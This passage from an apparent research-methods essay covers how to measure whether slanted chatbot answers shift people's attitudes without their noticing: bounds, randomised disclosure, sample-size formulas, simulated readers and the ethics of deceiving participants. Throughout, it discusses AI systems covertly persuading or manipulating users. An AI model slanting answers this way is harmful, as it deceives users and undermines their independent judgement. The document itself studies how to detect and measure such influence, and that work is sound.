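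Excluding participants who fail an attention check may remove the people who were influenced without noticing. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), some participants who were shown an AI summary said they hadn't seen one. The researchers point out that these people may have read the summary without recognising it as AI-generated, because the label was small or they knew little about AI.

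### Bounds and random disclosure

Some researchers will still want to know how much slant moves people who don't notice it. One method is to calculate the largest and smallest effects that the data allow. In the example, 60% of people report no slant after the slanted answer and 80% after the balanced one. If anyone who would report slant after the balanced answer would also report it after the slanted one, the 60% are people who would report no slant after either answer, and such people must make up three-quarters of the 80%. Nobody knows which three-quarters, but their average score must lie between the average of the lowest three-quarters of that group's scores and the average of the highest three-quarters.

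The top three-quarters of the scores in the table average 60, and the bottom three-quarters average about 56.7. The effect on people who never notice is therefore between 5 and 8.3 points, a range that includes the true value of 5. Real scores vary much more, and with an SD of 20 points the range would be about 17 points wide, too wide to be useful. Earlier attitude measurements as good as those of Velez and colleagues would narrow it to about 8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues used bounds of this kind for a similar problem, people who dropped out before giving their final opinion, and still found that AI was more persuasive than humans.

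The assumption that slant never makes anyone stop complaining is reasonable when the slant goes against readers' views, but it fails when the slant agrees with them. In the earlier example, the complaint rate among supporters fell from 24% to 16% as the answer moved towards their side.

The other method is to randomise disclosure. Everyone reads the same slanted answer, and a random half are told which way it leans. Any difference between the two groups in how far their opinions shift is an effect of telling them. To estimate the effect of noticing the slant, researchers can divide that difference by the increase in the share of people who noticed it. Velez and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to account for people whom their covert arguments never reached.

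In Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels raised the share of people who reported bias by 17.6 percentage points, from 22.3% to 39.9%, and lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points. Dividing 5.7 by 17.6 suggests that noticing reduced the chance of choosing a sponsored book by 32 points among the additional people who noticed. That would be strong protection, but the confidence interval for the labels' overall effect implies a range from a reduction of about 72 points to an increase of 6, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether noticing helps.

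The calculation also assumes that the labels affected choices only by making people report bias. That is doubtful, since a shopper could avoid a labelled book and still say there was no bias. A better experiment would ask detailed enough questions about what people had noticed to catch such cases.

### How many people it takes

Small effects need large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of δ standard deviations with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is

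n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) / δ².

R² is the share of the variation in final attitudes that earlier answers explain. Without earlier answers, detecting the covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 SD would take about 13,600 people per group.

Adjusting for people's earlier answers makes small effects much easier to detect. A simple comparison of Velez and colleagues' 1,154 covert-group respondents with the 1,412 others would have had a standard error of about 0.0397 SD. The researchers reduced it to 0.018 SD by adjusting for six earlier measurements of attitudes to UBI and a few other variables, which together explained about 79% of the variation. With that adjustment, about 2,800 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.034 SD. Velez and colleagues had fewer, so their chance of detecting an effect that size was only about 60%, even with the one-sided test they had planned.

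The full test has nine versions and two audiences. With 2,800 people for each combination, it would need about 50,000 people, seven times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues' trial. Showing that one audience moved 0.034 SD further than the other would take twice as many again.

A more modest test that looked for shifts of 0.10 SD would need only about 320 people per group. Testing whether people notice the slant would then require the larger sample. Ruling out a five-point rise in complaints takes about 800 people per group when the false-alarm rate is around 20%, and measuring attitudes beforehand probably won't reduce that number much. The total would be about 14,400 people, 40% more than in Google DeepMind's evaluation. A developer could afford that for a major model, though probably not for every update. Fitting a smooth curve across the nine versions, instead of comparing each one separately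 with the balanced answer, would reduce the number further.

### Does asking about bias create suspicion?

Asking people whether they noticed bias probably affects what they report. Nearly half the judges of unmanipulated debates reported bias, and some may have thought of it only because someone asked. If the question has the same effect on every version, comparing the share who notice slant with the false-alarm rate corrects for this. But the question might also prompt people to look back over an answer and find slant they had missed while reading. The share who notice would then be higher than in ordinary use, and the test would underestimate how much slant goes unnoticed.

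The open question in step 4 partly guards against this, but like the one in the search-engine experiments, it misses people who notice slant and don't mention it. The share who would notice in ordinary use is probably between the shares measured by the two questions.

A question about bias could also affect the attitudes that researchers measure weeks later. They can avoid this by asking only some people whether they noticed bias. The influence curve and the notice curve can come from different people, because random assignment makes the groups similar. In a test with 2,800 people per version, 800 could answer the questions about noticing and the other 2,000 could have their attitudes measured later. Researchers could also compare the two groups' later attitudes to see whether the questions had changed them.

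### Could AI-simulated readers replace people?

Simulated readers would be much cheaper than human ones. A researcher could tell a model to answer as a conservative from Florida or a liberal from California and run thousands of versions in an afternoon. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, and that a test with simulated users is reliable only if the simulation is accurate. They also found significant differences between the three countries, so a simulation that works for Americans might not work elsewhere. Simulated readers, like AI judges, may also miss whatever the chatbot tends to leave out.

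Simulated readers could still help to prepare the test, for example by finding versions that are too similar to be worth comparing. Developers might eventually also use them to check small updates between tests with people, if their predictions proved accurate. To find out, researchers could run the test with people on 20 topics, adjust the simulation to fit ten of them, and see whether it predicts both curves for each audience on the other ten. They would have to repeat this comparison for new models, since the simulation might be wrong about a new kind of slant.

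### Deceiving participants

Researchers can't tell people exactly how an answer is slanted and then measure whether they notice. *SHAPE* (2023) observes that ethics reviewers already struggle with deception in experiments and with what it means to consent to being influenced.

Participants can consent in general terms, as they did in Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial, which ethics boards at Yale and Columbia judged exempt. But a general notice about persuasion may make people warier than they are with their usual chatbot. The test would then understate unnoticed influence.

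After the experiment, researchers should explain what they did. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written information and a required quiz to make sure people had understood. The experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions, used hypothetical everyday scenarios, and ended by telling participants the best choice in each. For slanted answers, the obvious correction is to show people the arguments their version left out, then measure their attitudes again to see whether the correction worked.

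Correcting participants promptly conflicts with measuring their attitudes weeks later, because the correction has to wait until the last measurement is over. Researchers can limit the harm from this delay by using only accurate arguments, avoiding topics that involve personal decisions about health or money, and finishing well before any vote on the subject. They could also correct some people immediately and others later, which would show how much of the effect fades without correction.

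The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems that exist solely for scientific research, and the European Commission gives research on responses to subliminal or deceptive AI as an example. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules, including informed consent. An online experiment with fixed answers is probably exempt if the system has no other use. A live chatbot that a company slanted to see which customers noticed probably wouldn't be exempt.
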